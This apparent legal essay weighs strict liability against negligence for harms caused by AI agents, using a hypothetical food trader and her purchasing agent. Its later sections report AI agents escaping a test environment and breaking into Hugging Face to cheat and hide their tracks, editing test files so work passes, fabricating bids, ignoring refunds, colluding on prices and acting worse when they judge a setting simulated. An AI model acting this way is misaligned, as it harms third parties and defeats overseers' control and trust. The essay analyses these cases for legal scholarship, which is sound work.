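Slabe would not go further and make criminal liability strict, by which he means without such a defence. The US Supreme Court has mostly confined strict criminal liability to regulatory crimes with modest penalties, and it presumes that the prosecution must prove fault when the penalties and stigma are severe. He thinks that convicting a company that was ready to prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express. He also worries that such a rule would discourage useful work and be hard to pass. He is more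 sympathetic to strict liability outside serious crime. He thinks it may suit a missed reporting deadline, and he takes seriously Gabriel Weil's proposal to make AI developers pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, as keepers of wild animals do.

The point about condemnation, which applies Feinberg's and Duff's concern to companies, is the most persuasive of these reasons. It holds even if companies have no feelings, because if courts convict careful and careless developers alike, the public can't tell from a conviction which of them to distrust.

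Slabe's offence is still a strict liability offence in the wide sense of the term, since the prosecution need not prove fault. He describes it as a negligence offence in which the defendant has to prove its innocence. Husak and McLaughlin worried that under such offences a blameless person with poor records might be convicted. This is less troubling for a large company, which can keep good records of its safety tests and cannot go to prison. It would be more troubling if a legislature extended the offence to someone like Keane.

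As drafted, the offence would not reach her, because she did not develop Porter. Crateworks might escape too, since it deployed the agent but did not train the model. Harrow Labs developed the model and probably also deployed it, by offering it to firms like Crateworks. So the offence might apply only to the principal that knew least about the cinnamon. The wording makes sense for an intrusion by a developer's own agents, which is what Slabe had in mind, but a legislature that wanted to cover ordinary commerce would have to write "developed or deployed".

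### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents internally with reduced safeguards. By Slabe's account, the agents escaped their closed environment and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and at least one other company, to cheat on the test and cover their tracks. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage and did not sue. Slabe thinks that a human who did what the agents did would have committed several crimes, but that no existing offence squarely fits OpenAI.

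If it had been an absolute liability offence for a company's agents to break into someone else's computers, OpenAI would have been guilty whatever precautions it had taken. Two of the four reasons for penalising a principal, the choice to use agents and the ability to reduce the risk, would have applied more strongly to OpenAI than to Keane. OpenAI was developer, deployer and user at once, since it built the agents, chose to run them with reduced safeguards and controlled the environment. Nobody else could have done as much to prevent the intrusion, and Hugging Face was as helpless as the public in *Dotterweich*. The profit argument is less clear, because a company gains from testing its products but not from their cheating on the test. The penalty could have been modest, but a conviction for breaking into another company would carry far more stigma than one for a mislabelled bottle.

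Diamantis's proposal requires that the firm benefit from what the AI system does. OpenAI benefited from running the test but probably not from the break-in, so whether it meets this requirement would depend on which counts as the relevant activity. Slabe's offence requires no benefit and covers internal use, so the prosecution would have to show only that the harm was serious enough. OpenAI would then have to prove that its precautions were reasonable.

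O'Keefe and colleagues' point about agents that act worse than their principals also applies in part. Slabe does not suggest that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack another company, but OpenAI knew it had reduced the safeguards, something the householder who tapped "Yes" could not do. Whether that was careless depends on how well OpenAI had sealed the test environment and what it had reason to expect. Slabe does not claim to know the answer. He thinks a criminal court should hear the evidence, and an offence of absolute liability would make most of that evidence irrelevant to guilt.

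The same evidence would matter for individual officers. Under *Park*, a prosecutor would look for someone with the authority to stop the test or strengthen the environment, not just the person at the top of the company. An engineer who followed instructions and had no say over the safeguards might well be powerless in the Court's sense, but an executive who approved the reduced safeguards would not be.

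Later incidents will be easier to judge. After the attack, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three intrusions it had not noticed, which came from environments left unsealed because of a misunderstanding. Meta made a similar disclosure in August. Developers that run such tests have now been warned, much as Park was by the letter about Philadelphia. If one of them leaves a test environment unsealed again, prosecutors will have a good case that it was negligent, and the blamelessness objection will help it little.

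## What reasonable care requires of an agent that does not tire

If the statute on adulterated food allowed a due-diligence defence, a court would have to decide how much care was reasonable. Keane could not blame a missed warning on a tired clerk, because her AI agent, Porter, does the checking.

There is a simple argument that the reasonable-care excuse is lost when an AI agent does the checking. How much care is reasonable depends on what care costs and on the abilities of whoever takes it. An AI agent can check documents very cheaply and does not tire, so it is reasonable to expect much more checking from it than from a clerk. That much checking would prevent nearly all violations, so few would occur despite reasonable care. Courts would then nearly always reach the same verdict under strict liability as under a rule that required negligence, and the blamelessness objection would lose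 most of its practical importance.

### The Hand formula

The test of negligence behind Simons's objection to a duty of extraordinary care is called the Hand formula, after the American judge Learned Hand. The lawyer Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies it to AI. In symbols, reasonable care requires a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) times the loss (L):

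B < P × L

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of US law on civil wrongs, lists much the same factors: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions (quoted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*). Open Casebook's *Introduction to Negligence* calls the idea that reasonable care is a matter of costs and benefits "influential (but always controversial)".

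Suppose a check would prevent a 0.1 percent chance of a $5,000 loss. The check is worth $5 (0.001 × $5,000). Reasonable care does not require a clerk to make it if it takes $20 of the clerk's time, but does require an agent to make it if the computation costs two cents.

The difference grows when an agent can check repeatedly. Suppose 0.2 percent of consignments contain lead, and each check catches half of the contaminated consignments that earlier checks missed.

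| Check | Chance of harm it prevents | What it is worth | Required at $20? | Required at two cents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1% | $5.00 | No | Yes |
| Second | 0.05% | $2.50 | No | Yes |
| Fourth | 0.0125% | 63 cents | No | Yes |
| Eighth | 0.00078% | 3.9 cents | No | Yes |
| Ninth | 0.00039% | 1.95 cents | No | No |

If a check costs $20, reasonable care requires none, so a careful clerk handling 128,000 consignments would let through the 256 that contain lead. If a check costs two cents, reasonable care requires eight, and only one of those 256 would get through.

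These numbers favour the argument, partly because they rest on the assumption that repeated checks keep finding what earlier ones missed. They also leave out some costs. Cheap computation makes reading cheap, but a laboratory test still costs $150 whoever orders it. Even a perfect test would be worth only $10 here, so Porter need not order one. False alarms are also part of the burden. If each check has a 1 percent chance of holding up a good consignment, at a cost of $50, the full cost of a check is 52 cents, and reasonable care requires four checks instead of eight.

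Somebody also has to build the checks. Herbosch (2025) notes in *Liability for AI Agents* that automation is often faster and cheaper than human work, but that AI systems may need significant investment before they perform well. Running a check costs two cents only after a developer has paid to build it.

Even if eight checks are reasonable, it does not follow that most violations involve negligence. Suppose agents make all eight checks on 1,280,000 consignments, and about ten contaminated consignments get through despite this reasonable care. Strict liability would allow a conviction in all ten cases, and a negligence rule in none. Now suppose the agents skip every check on 1 percent of the consignments. About 36 contaminated consignments get through, ten of them despite every reasonable check, so about 28 percent of the violations are blameless. That is far more than the very small proportion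 Simons would accept under a strict rule. Making all eight checks greatly reduces the number of blameless violations, but their proportion depends on how often people are careless.

Juries may not reason this way. According to research that O'Keefe and colleagues describe in the workshop proceedings, jurors judging negligence give much more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost or effectiveness. Arbel found that language models do the same. If most traders' agents made three checks, a jury might think three were enough, although eight would be worth the money. An agent left to decide what was reasonable might also stop at three.

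### Holding better-equipped actors to more

Courts already expect more of people with unusual skill. Justice Abrahamson (2015) explained this rule in *Dakter v. Cavallino*, a Wisconsin case about a collision between a car and a 65-foot truck. The truck driver had 31 years' experience. An expert told the jury that a truck with an empty trailer takes longer to stop, and that drivers should slow by a third on wet roads. The judge told the jurors to ask what a reasonable truck driver with a commercial licence would have done, and they attributed 65 percent of the negligence to the truck driver. He complained that this instruction held him to a higher standard than other motorists.

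The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his complaint. It relied partly on section 12 of the Restatement (Third), which treats skills or knowledge beyond those of most people as "circumstances to be taken into account" in deciding whether someone was reasonably careful. The standard is still ordinary care, but a reasonable person who knows how an empty trailer behaves will slow down, even though an ordinary motorist might not have that knowledge.

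The court also quoted an earlier Restatement, which refers to an actor's "superior attention, perception, memory". Porter has plenty of attention and memory, at least for documents. But both Restatements are about people who use their own abilities, and Keane's memory does not improve when she subscribes to Porter. It would be more natural to treat Porter as a cheap precaution available to her, since the Hand formula already takes such precautions into account.

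Ben-Shahar and Porat (2016), in *Personalizing Negligence Law*, note that standards tailored to the individual are still the exception. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), an English court refused to apply a more forgiving standard to a man of limited intelligence who had caused a fire, because liability would otherwise vary like "the length of the foot of each individual". Courts do set different standards for some groups, such as doctors and children. Ben-Shahar and Porat want to fit the standard to each person, now that data about individuals is easier to obtain. For example, if a costly safety device works well only for skilled drivers, the law might require only them to install it.

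They distinguish an actor's skill at taking precautions from the risk the actor creates to begin with, and the two can have opposite effects on how much precaution is reasonable. Porter can check certificates with little effort, which is a reason to expect more checks. But if it also chooses better suppliers than a clerk would, fewer of its consignments contain lead, and each check prevents less harm. An agent that chooses suppliers well may therefore need to make fewer checks than one that chooses badly.

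There is also a case against raising the standard for the most able. Baker and Parameswaran (2023), in *Reasonableness*, model two actors working towards a goal, each of whom knows how burdensome effort is for himself but not for the other. They find that a planner who knows both burdens would still set a common standard for many people, because this helps them coordinate and avoids wasted effort. The planner would lower the standard for the least able but never raise it for anyone. Similarly, a food shop that doesn't know how much checking its supplier's agent can do may find it easier to rely on one standard for all wholesalers.

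In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that people should not generally be able to reduce their duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one. This principle would at least prevent the standard of care from falling. They would judge the use of AI programs by objective standards, such as reasonableness, because the programs have no intentions to examine. When the law applies a more lenient, subjective test to people, it is often to protect their liberty, for instance so that fear of a lawsuit does not stop them from speaking, but Ayres and Balkin say that today's programs have no such liberty to protect.

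Under this principle, Keane could not excuse a missed warning by saying that software rather than a clerk missed it. But the principle only prevents her use of software from reducing her duty. It does not show that she must do more than a trader with a good clerk, so the argument from tireless checking needs further support.

### Standards of care for AI agents

The workshop proceedings describe several proposals to hold AI to a higher standard than people. Thomas Burri, a speaker at the workshop, was among those who doubted that human performance was the right baseline. Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, thinks that baseline is too low, because AI can and should do better than people at many tasks. Karni Chagal-Feferkorn (2018) compared algorithms with professionals. The law requires more of a doctor than of a layperson, and more again of a recognised specialist, so it might require still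 more of an algorithm.

Diamantis would call an AI system negligent if it causes injury more often than the average for all actors, human and AI, who do the same kind of thing. He includes humans because there are often too few comparable AI systems to provide a baseline on their own. Suppose human clerks ship 900,000 consignments a year and 180 of them contain lead, while AI agents ship 100,000 and five contain lead. The combined rate is 18.5 per 100,000. If Porter's rate is 10 per 100,000, it is not negligent under this test, even though its rate is twice the average for AI agents.

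Now suppose agents take over most of the trade. Agents ship 900,000 consignments, of which 45 are contaminated, and clerks ship 100,000, of which 20 are contaminated. The combined contamination rate falls to 6.5 per 100,000, and Porter, whose record has not changed, becomes negligent. Diamantis intends the standard to become more demanding as algorithms improve and spread. He prefers it to strict corporate liability, which he thinks would discourage innovation and put domestic companies at a disadvantage.

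This proposal fits the argument from tireless checking less well than it seems to. If Porter's rate is below the combined rate, Porter passes the test even for a consignment on which it skipped a two-cent check that would have found the lead. Every violation by an agent that passes would then lead to different verdicts under negligence and strict liability. The proposal helps in deciding whether an agent should be on the market, but it is little help in judging a particular consignment, which is what a criminal court has to do.

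*How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (Chagal-Feferkorn, 2021) developed a "reasonable algorithm" standard that accounts for differences in how algorithms and people make decisions. According to the workshop proceedings' summary, a court would look at both the AI system and its developer, and would require less care of the developer the more reasonably the system behaved. A court would not need to examine Harrow Labs's training methods very closely if Porter had followed up every warning, but the developer would have more to explain if Porter had ignored an obvious one.

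This comes closer to what a court needs, because it separates the agent's behaviour from the developer's care. It does not cover Keane, who is a user. A poor performance by Porter may be a good reason to investigate all three principals, but the investigation might find that only one of them was careless.

### Whose care is meant

The argument from tireless checking is weakest in the step from what Porter could have done to what Keane should have done. Suppose Porter did not compare the certificate with earlier ones because somebody at Crateworks had switched that check off. Keane could neither see nor change the setting, and Crateworks had told her that Porter made the comparison. The check would have cost Crateworks two cents, so somebody ought to have made sure that it ran. But Keane wasn't careless, because she could not have found out at any reasonable expense that it was off.

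A civil court might still make Keane compensate the shops. Ayres and Balkin compare people who use AI to employers, who often have to pay for harm their staff cause at work. But an employer can owe compensation without being at fault, so such a judgment would not show that Keane had been careless.

Keane may have been careless in choosing Porter. If the trade press had reported that Porter often accepted forged certificates, and she picked it because it was cheap, she was careless before it bought anything. Ayres and Balkin would hold people liable for negligently using a program that nobody had properly trained. But Keane cannot test a model as a laboratory can, so if she read the available reviews and Porter had a good record, she probably chose with reasonable care, even if the record later turned out to be misleading.

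She might instead have set the agent up badly. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He said he could not pay that, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao thinks he had authorised the agent to arrange access but not to commit so much money. Since he was asleep, any carelessness on his part must have come earlier. If the agent let him set a spending limit and he didn't bother, he was partly at fault. If it had no such setting, its designer is more likely to be at fault.

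Supervision is harder because Keane, unlike Porter, gets tired. Htin describes how people watching a system that is usually right become less attentive and come to trust it too much. In a 2016 experiment, participants in a simulated fire followed a robot towards a blocked exit, although it had malfunctioned earlier and a safe route was clearly marked. A supervisor may also be unable to check the results. Htin says that if a hospital uses AI because it can detect patterns in scans that no doctor can see, the burden of verifying its results approaches infinity.

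The Hand formula therefore gives a different answer for Keane than for Porter. If reviewing an order takes $20 of her time and would prevent a 0.1 percent chance of a $5,000 loss, an expected loss of $5, she need not do it. The same is true of a trader with a clerk. But suppose $20 of her time each week would let her read a summary of Porter's last 50 orders and discover that it had stopped comparing certificates. If fixing this would prevent the same risk in each of the next 50 orders, reading the summary would be worth $250. Reasonable supervision would then require her to read it each week, but not to repeat Porter's work.

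How much supervision is reasonable also depends on how reliable the agent is. In 2024, Ayres and Balkin discussed people who publish false accusations invented by a language model. They said that users had to take reasonable steps to verify what these models produced, but that some future models might make such mistakes so rarely that users could reasonably rely on them. So as agents improve, reasonable care may require less supervision.

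The remaining possibility is a fault in design, which mostly concerns Crateworks and Harrow Labs. Ayres and Balkin compare a badly designed AI system to a defective product, and would judge it by weighing its risks against its usefulness. They would give each company a duty that depends on whether it trains a model, adapts it or offers it to the public, and a warning to users would not excuse careless design.

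The low cost of checking matters most at this stage. If Crateworks handles 100,000 consignments a year, a two-cent check on each costs $2,000 in total. If each check prevents an expected loss of $5, the total benefit is $500,000, and Crateworks would find it very hard to justify leaving the check off. Htin makes the related point that a developer can make a system easier to oversee for much less than it would cost all its users to try to supervise it. He would therefore presume a developer negligent after an unexplained harm, unless it could show that it had followed a recognised process for managing risks.

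Yao proposes a more specific standard for developers. An agent should check its actions against the limits its user has set, be open about what it does and doesn't know, confirm its course while running, and keep a log that investigators can use. The log would help them tell whether the fault lay in Keane telling Porter to skip the comparison, Crateworks switching it off, or the model detecting a discrepancy but giving it too little weight.

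Yao explains that California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a standalone defence. Keane could not win such a case merely by saying that Porter had acted on its own. The rule is sensible, because otherwise people would have an incentive to give agents as much freedom as possible. But Keane would be making a different defence if she showed that she had chosen a sound agent, set it up properly and read its reports.

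### Strict liability under another name

If a court finds the right principal and holds that reasonable care now requires it to order eight checks where it once required none, negligence may begin to look like strict liability. The truck driver in *Dakter* had a similar worry, and even an appeal court that upheld the verdict against him feared that jurors might misunderstand the instruction. Abrahamson answered that a skilled driver meets the standard by using the skill he has. A food company would likewise meet it by making the checks that are worth their cost. In the example above, the company has to make the eighth check but not the ninth. If the lead gets past all eight, it has a complete defence to negligence, whereas it would have no defence under absolute liability.

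The worry is more serious in practice, because courts judge after the event. Htin warns that people may reason that if an accident happened, somebody must have been careless. With AI agents, a critic will nearly always be able to name a cheap check that would have found the problem. Suppose there are 1,000 rare contaminants, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $5,000 loss, and Porter can check the paperwork for any of them for two cents. Each check is worth only half a cent, so reasonable care does not require it. Checking for all 1,000 would cost $20 and prevent an expected loss of $5, just like the check that was too expensive for the clerk. But after a customer falls ill and the contaminant is identified, a prosecutor can say that a two-cent check would have prevented the illness. The court has to ask whether that check was worth making when nobody knew which contaminant,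 if any, would cause harm.

Nearly all of this comes from tort law, where a negligent defendant usually pays compensation. Criminal law often requires more. Under the Model Penal Code, a person is criminally negligent only if her conduct is a gross deviation from what a reasonable person would do. A company that made seven checks when eight were worthwhile might owe damages even though its lapse was too small to count as criminal negligence. It might still be convicted of a strict-liability offence if it could not prove due diligence, a defence that requires all reasonable care.

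The greater danger for Keane is that a court will treat every check Porter missed as her own carelessness. Her liability would not be absolute, because she could still prove due diligence by showing that Porter had made every worthwhile check. But if Porter had missed one, Keane would be liable however well she had chosen and supervised the agent. The Supreme Court of Canada wanted to spare employers that result in *Sault Ste. Marie*, where it made an employer's liability depend on the employer's own diligence.

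## Violations that checking cannot prevent

A company that makes every worthwhile check will still sometimes break the law. How often it can plead the reasonable-care excuse depends on what causes the violations, because another check can greatly reduce violations from some causes but has no effect on those from others.

### Four causes

Most violations in Keane's trade would have one of four causes.

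| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Unclear law | The statute bans "harmful" colourings, and no court has decided whether a new dye is harmful |
| A fact that someone could have found | The laboratory certificate belongs to a different batch |
| A fact that no available check reveals | The lead is in a single jar, and testing a jar uses it up |
| An event outside anyone's control | A stranger tampers with the sealed jars on the way to the shops |

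When the law is unclear, the courts may not have settled the question yet. Porter could read every judgment about food colouring and still not know how a court will treat the new dye. The reasonable-care excuse seldom helps here, because the Supreme Court of Canada held in *R. v. Molis* (1980) that due diligence means taking care to obey the law, not taking care to find out what the law is. Canadian courts make an exception for people who reasonably relied on an official's wrong advice, so Keane would do better to ask the regulator than to have Porter reread the cases.

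In most legal mistakes, the rule is clear enough but the trader has not found it, and AI agents are getting much better at finding such rules. O'Keefe and colleagues report in the workshop proceedings that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law-school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's later o3 earned several A+ grades. Unlike a student sitting a law exam, though, a trader has to work out for herself which facts matter. Research tools have also made mistakes that an exam might not expose. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports 2024 tests that put more than 200 questions to commercial legal-research tools. The specialist tools gave false answers, or cited sources that did not support them, between 17 and 33 percent of the time. Current tools probably do better, but under *Molis* Keane would gain little by showing that she had reasonably trusted Porter's reading of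 a rule.

Porter's checks cannot catch the stranger who tampers with the jars, because there is nothing to find when Porter checks. In *Parker v Alder* the milk was pure when it left the farm, so no amount of testing there would have revealed a problem. A better seal might have stopped the tampering, but a seal is a physical precaution and costs the same whether a clerk or an agent orders it.

It is harder to distinguish a fact that someone could have found from one that no available check reveals. Two decisions of the House of Lords, then the highest court in Britain, show how much this distinction depends on the checks available at the time.

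### A forged prescription

In *PSGB v Storkwain Ltd* (1986), a pharmacist supplied prescription drugs to someone who presented prescriptions with a forged doctor's signature. The pharmacist believed the prescriptions were genuine, but the House of Lords upheld the conviction. Some sections of the Medicines Act 1968 mentioned a guilty mind and the section the pharmacist had breached did not, so the Lords read it as an offence of strict liability. In a lower court, Mr Justice Farquharson had said that Parliament might think it necessary to hold pharmacists "more strictly accountable" because they are in a position to put illicit drugs on the market.

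An AI agent in the pharmacist's place could have compared the signature with earlier ones from the same doctor. This would probably have failed because the forger had copied the doctor's signature, and repeating the comparison would have failed for the same reason. Checking for unusual drugs or quantities might have raised suspicion, but honest patients sometimes need unusual drugs too.

The best check would have been to ask the doctor, using contact details from an official register rather than the prescription. The pharmacist could also have done that, but telephoning about every prescription would have taken hours a day and kept people waiting for their medicine. If surgeries could answer such queries automatically, an agent could send one for every prescription with almost no effort. A pharmacy that left out the query would then lose the excuse that it could not have discovered a copied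 signature.

Checking would still miss some forgeries. A thief who had stolen the doctor's login could issue a prescription and also answer the agent's query about it. Every source the agent could consult would then support the forged prescription, and the pharmacy would be blameless for filling it.

Farquharson's reason supports asking a pharmacist to make more checks than a newspaper seller, but it is a much weaker reason to convict a pharmacist who has made all of those checks.

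Tireless checking would have helped more with a mistake at an English pharmacy in 2007. A locum pharmacist was working a ten-hour shift without a proper break, and the pharmacy dispensed about 300 items that day. She or an assistant stuck the label for a steroid on a box of blood-pressure pills. Both the label and the box were on the counter, and a scanner that compared them would very likely have caught the mistake.

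### A caterpillar in the peas

*Smedleys Ltd v Breed* (1974) began when a shopper in Dorset opened a tin of peas and found a green caterpillar. Smedleys had canned about 3.5 million tins that season and received only four complaints about foreign matter. The caterpillar was about the same size, weight and colour as a pea, so it had got past the sorting machines and the inspectors. Canning had sterilised it, and it was harmless. The magistrates accepted that the company had taken all reasonable care.

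The statute allowed a defence if the foreign matter was an "unavoidable consequence" of collecting or preparing the food. Smedleys argued that nobody could fill millions of tins with peas without an occasional caterpillar getting in. The House of Lords upheld the conviction, holding that reasonable care was not enough for this defence. It may have been inevitable that some tin would contain a caterpillar, but an inspector could have removed this one.

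By that reasoning hardly anything is unavoidable, since somebody can nearly always name a missed check afterwards. It is fairer to judge Smedleys by its whole system, and four complaints in 3.5 million tins is little more than one in a million. Viscount Dilhorne seems to have been uneasy about the result. He suggested that if a prosecution did nothing for consumers, magistrates could grant an absolute discharge, which would leave a careful canner with a conviction but no penalty.

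An agent that only read documents could not have helped Smedleys, because the caterpillar was not recorded in any document. The agent would have needed a camera over the conveyor belt and a way to remove the caterpillar. Some modern sorting machines use infrared light, in which an insect and a pea of the same green can look different, so a canner today might be able to detect a caterpillar that Smedleys could not.

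Whether reasonable care requires the machine depends on its cost and the harm it would prevent. If each complaint represents $100 of harm, the four complaints come to $400 in a season, and no sensible canner would buy an expensive machine to prevent that. If the machine might also find stones and glass, which do more damage, buying it could easily be justified. In either case, the relevant cost is that of the equipment, which an agent's tirelessness does little to reduce.

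### How much repeated checking achieves

A short formula shows what happens when some violations escape every check. Let *s* be the share of violations that no check can reveal, and *q* the share of the other violations that a single check misses. If *n* checks are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely, they miss this share of all violations:

s + (1 − s)qⁿ

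Suppose 500 of every 100,000 shipments break a rule. Of these violations, 1 percent are undetectable by any check, and each check misses 4 percent of the rest. One check then misses about 25 violations (4.96 percent), which include the 5 that no check can detect and about 20 of the other 495. Suppose also that each check wrongly flags 1 percent of the 99,500 lawful shipments, and that a single flag is enough to stop a shipment.

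| Independent checks | Violations missed | Lawful shipments stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.8 | 995 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 1,980 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 2,955 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 9,514 |

Adding checks never brings the number of violations below five, but it keeps increasing the number of lawful shipments stopped. If stopping a lawful shipment costs $50, the second check costs about $2,600 in false alarms for each extra violation it catches, and the third costs about $64,000. If a violation does $5,000 of harm, it is worth making the second check but not the third.

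The company could do better by making three checks and stopping a shipment only if at least two of them flag it. It would then miss about seven violations and stop only about 30 lawful shipments. On these figures, an agent that stops a shipment after a single flag does much more harm overall, even though it may look more careful.

More checks also raise the proportion of remaining violations that are undiscoverable. After one check, about 20 percent were undiscoverable (five of roughly 25), and after three checks, nearly all were. If everyone makes the checks, an absolute rule will therefore convict fewer people, but almost all of them will be blameless, which makes the rule harder to defend under Simons's test of proportions.

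### Checks that fail together

The formula assumes that the checks are independent, but they are not if Porter reads the same certificate three times with the same model. Each reading relies on the same document and the same training, so whatever caused an error in the first reading will probably cause it again.

Suppose three-quarters of the model's misses come from a style of forgery that it can never detect. One check still misses about 25 violations. Three checks by the same model now miss about 20 instead of five, and ten checks also miss about 20. Five of these are violations that nothing could reveal, and about 15 are forgeries that this model cannot detect. The forgeries should not count as unavoidable merely because Porter checked ten times, since a different model or an email to the laboratory might have exposed them all.

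Apple's 2019 settlement with the US Treasury is a real example. In 2015 the Treasury blacklisted a Slovenian software company called SIS d.o.o. ("d.o.o." is the Slovenian equivalent of "Ltd"). Apple's records listed the company in capitals, as "SIS DOO", and its automated screening tool did not match the two names. Repeating the check did not help, because the tool missed the match every time it ran. Apple went on hosting the company's apps for about two years and made 47 payments connected with them. It paid $466,912 to settle.

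Amazon paid $134,523 in 2020 over orders that included some from Crimea, Iran and Syria. According to the Treasury, its screening had failed to flag an address in "Yalta, Krimea". In several hundred other instances, the system missed names and addresses that matched the blacklist exactly. Both companies reported their apparent violations voluntarily, and the Treasury treated both cases as non-egregious, which reduced what they paid. Good faith was not a defence, however, because civil liability is strict.

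A current language model could easily recognize that "SIS DOO" and "SIS d.o.o." are the same company, so a firm that made Apple's mistake today would have a weak claim to have taken reasonable care. But looser matching also stops payments to innocent people with similar names.

Using several models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

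A more recent study, *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026), gives similar but less direct evidence. It examined 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. Models from three companies checked the emails for false claims, manipulation, threats and proposals to fix prices. The main model flagged 12.6 percent of the emails, and at least one of the three flagged 16.6 percent, so the two extra models found about 100 emails that the first had missed. All three flagged fewer emails than a human reader did in a validation sample. That sample had only 50 emails, and the reader was the researcher who had written the definitions, so it is weak evidence of how much the models missed together.

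Porter's checks would be more independent if they drew on different evidence. Asking the laboratory whether it issued the certificate can expose a forgery that rereading the certificate might miss. Testing a jar of the cinnamon is better still, because even a forger who had falsified the laboratory's records could not change what is in the jar. But testing brings back the $150 laboratory bill, so cheap computation helps least with the cost of the checks most likely to catch what Porter missed.

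### Checks that agents leave out

An agent that can check a claim may not do so, or may check it and ignore the result. Li and colleagues found cases of both. Of 755 emails containing at least one claim that the sender could have settled with its own tools, only 20.5 percent were sent immediately after the sender checked any such claim.

The agents made 137 false claims about payments. They could have found the correct facts in their bank records every time, and in 73 percent of cases the agent had read those records within the previous simulated day.

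The agents also made 70 false claims about transfers of products, such as having sent stock to a rival. No tool could verify those claims, because the inventory tools showed only what an agent had now and kept no history of transfers. But each agent had taken part in the transfers it described and had a place to keep notes. A developer could also have made these facts discoverable by having the software record each transfer. When a firm pleads that its agent had no way to find something out, a court should therefore ask whether better records would have made it possible.

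Even if agents do not tire, they may economise on effort because every step they take costs money. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes research by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, who worked with Andon Labs, the company that runs the vending simulation. They had 20 commercially available models each manage a vending machine for a simulated year and told them to maximise profit. The agents paid $2 a day to operate, plus a fee for the text they processed, so thinking cost money. According to their logs, the agents at first weighed refund requests carefully but later dismissed most of them, often without review.

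A tired clerk might have done the same, but the agent's incentives are easier to change. If Crateworks sets Porter up so that each extra check counts against Porter, and Porter then skips the checks, Crateworks has created the carelessness and can hardly argue that reasonable care would not have helped.

### Rules that agents can state and still break

Another check cannot prevent a violation that the agent has already noticed and goes ahead with anyway. In its research on misbehaving agents, Anthropic distinguishes a model that misses a harm from one that recognises the harm and proceeds, because the two need different safeguards.

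Several recent tests have produced the second kind of behaviour. Andon Labs ran its simulation with Claude Opus 5 in the summer of 2026. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model finished with a record average balance but fabricated supplier bids. According to Inc. Russia, it deliberately ignored requests from customers who were owed refunds. It also proposed or joined price cartels in all six runs with competitors, and sometimes made promises while planning to break them.

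Models from more than one company show this pattern. *Frontier AI agents violate ethical constraints 30–50% of time, pressured by KPIs* describes a test of 12 models in which some tasks pressured them to meet performance targets. Their violation rates ranged from 1.3 to 71.4 percent. In a separate evaluation, the same models often recognised that their actions had been unethical. Raconteur's *AI agents consistently violate EU law* reports on tests by Aithos, which gave agents office tasks that they could not complete without breaking EU rules. The best model complied with the law in 54 percent of cases, GPT 5.5 in 38 percent and Kimi K2.6 in 7 percent. Because refusal was the only lawful response to these tasks, the figures do not predict how often an agent would break the law when filling ordinary orders.

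It is also unclear how much of this misconduct was deliberate. Soltes told the Harvard Gazette that what he and Jung observed "was not an accident". Li and colleagues, who studied agents in the same simulated business, are more cautious. They had summaries of the reasoning behind 218 of the emails that their main model had flagged for their content. The summaries confirmed a bad intention in 33 of these, but in none of the 131 flagged for false factual claims. Some intentions may have been missing from the summaries, but many of the false claims could have been mistakes.

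Some agents may also behave worse because they identify the setting as artificial. In the logs that Andon Labs published in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the model Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Andon Labs also offers a more worrying interpretation, while warning against reading too much into one test. Fable 5 would lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it do so. Its choices might have depended on how easily others could detect the act rather than on how much harm it would do. An agent like that would resemble Holmes's bad man, and it would be most dangerous where Keane could not see what it was doing.

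One cause of rule-breaking, unclear priority between instructions, is easy to remove. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave agents programming tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification. The instructions said that the work would be accepted when all tests passed and that it should follow the specification, but did not say which took priority. Five models cheated, in 88 percent of the relevant cases overall. One of them edited the test file, reasoning that the instruction not to modify it was meant for normal cases and this one was special. When the instructions made the priority clear, the five models never cheated in the matching cases. Two Claude models had followed the specification even without this clarification.

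Keane might create the same problem by telling Porter to ship every order by Friday and to obey the food rules, without saying which matters more. If one more sentence would have prevented the violation, she took less than reasonable care. But a clear instruction does not always work as well as it did in that experiment. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that explicit, task-specific prohibitions made language models less willing to carry out dishonest instructions but usually did not eliminate that willingness.

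The wording of an agent's instructions can also make violations more likely. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol) tested 12 models and found that stating the penalty for a violation can lead a model to weigh that penalty against the benefits of breaking the rule, and to favour breaking it, instead of treating the rule as a legal duty. If Crateworks mentioned the fine in Porter's instructions, Porter might start to weigh the fine against the benefits of skipping the laboratory test, as a henchman would.

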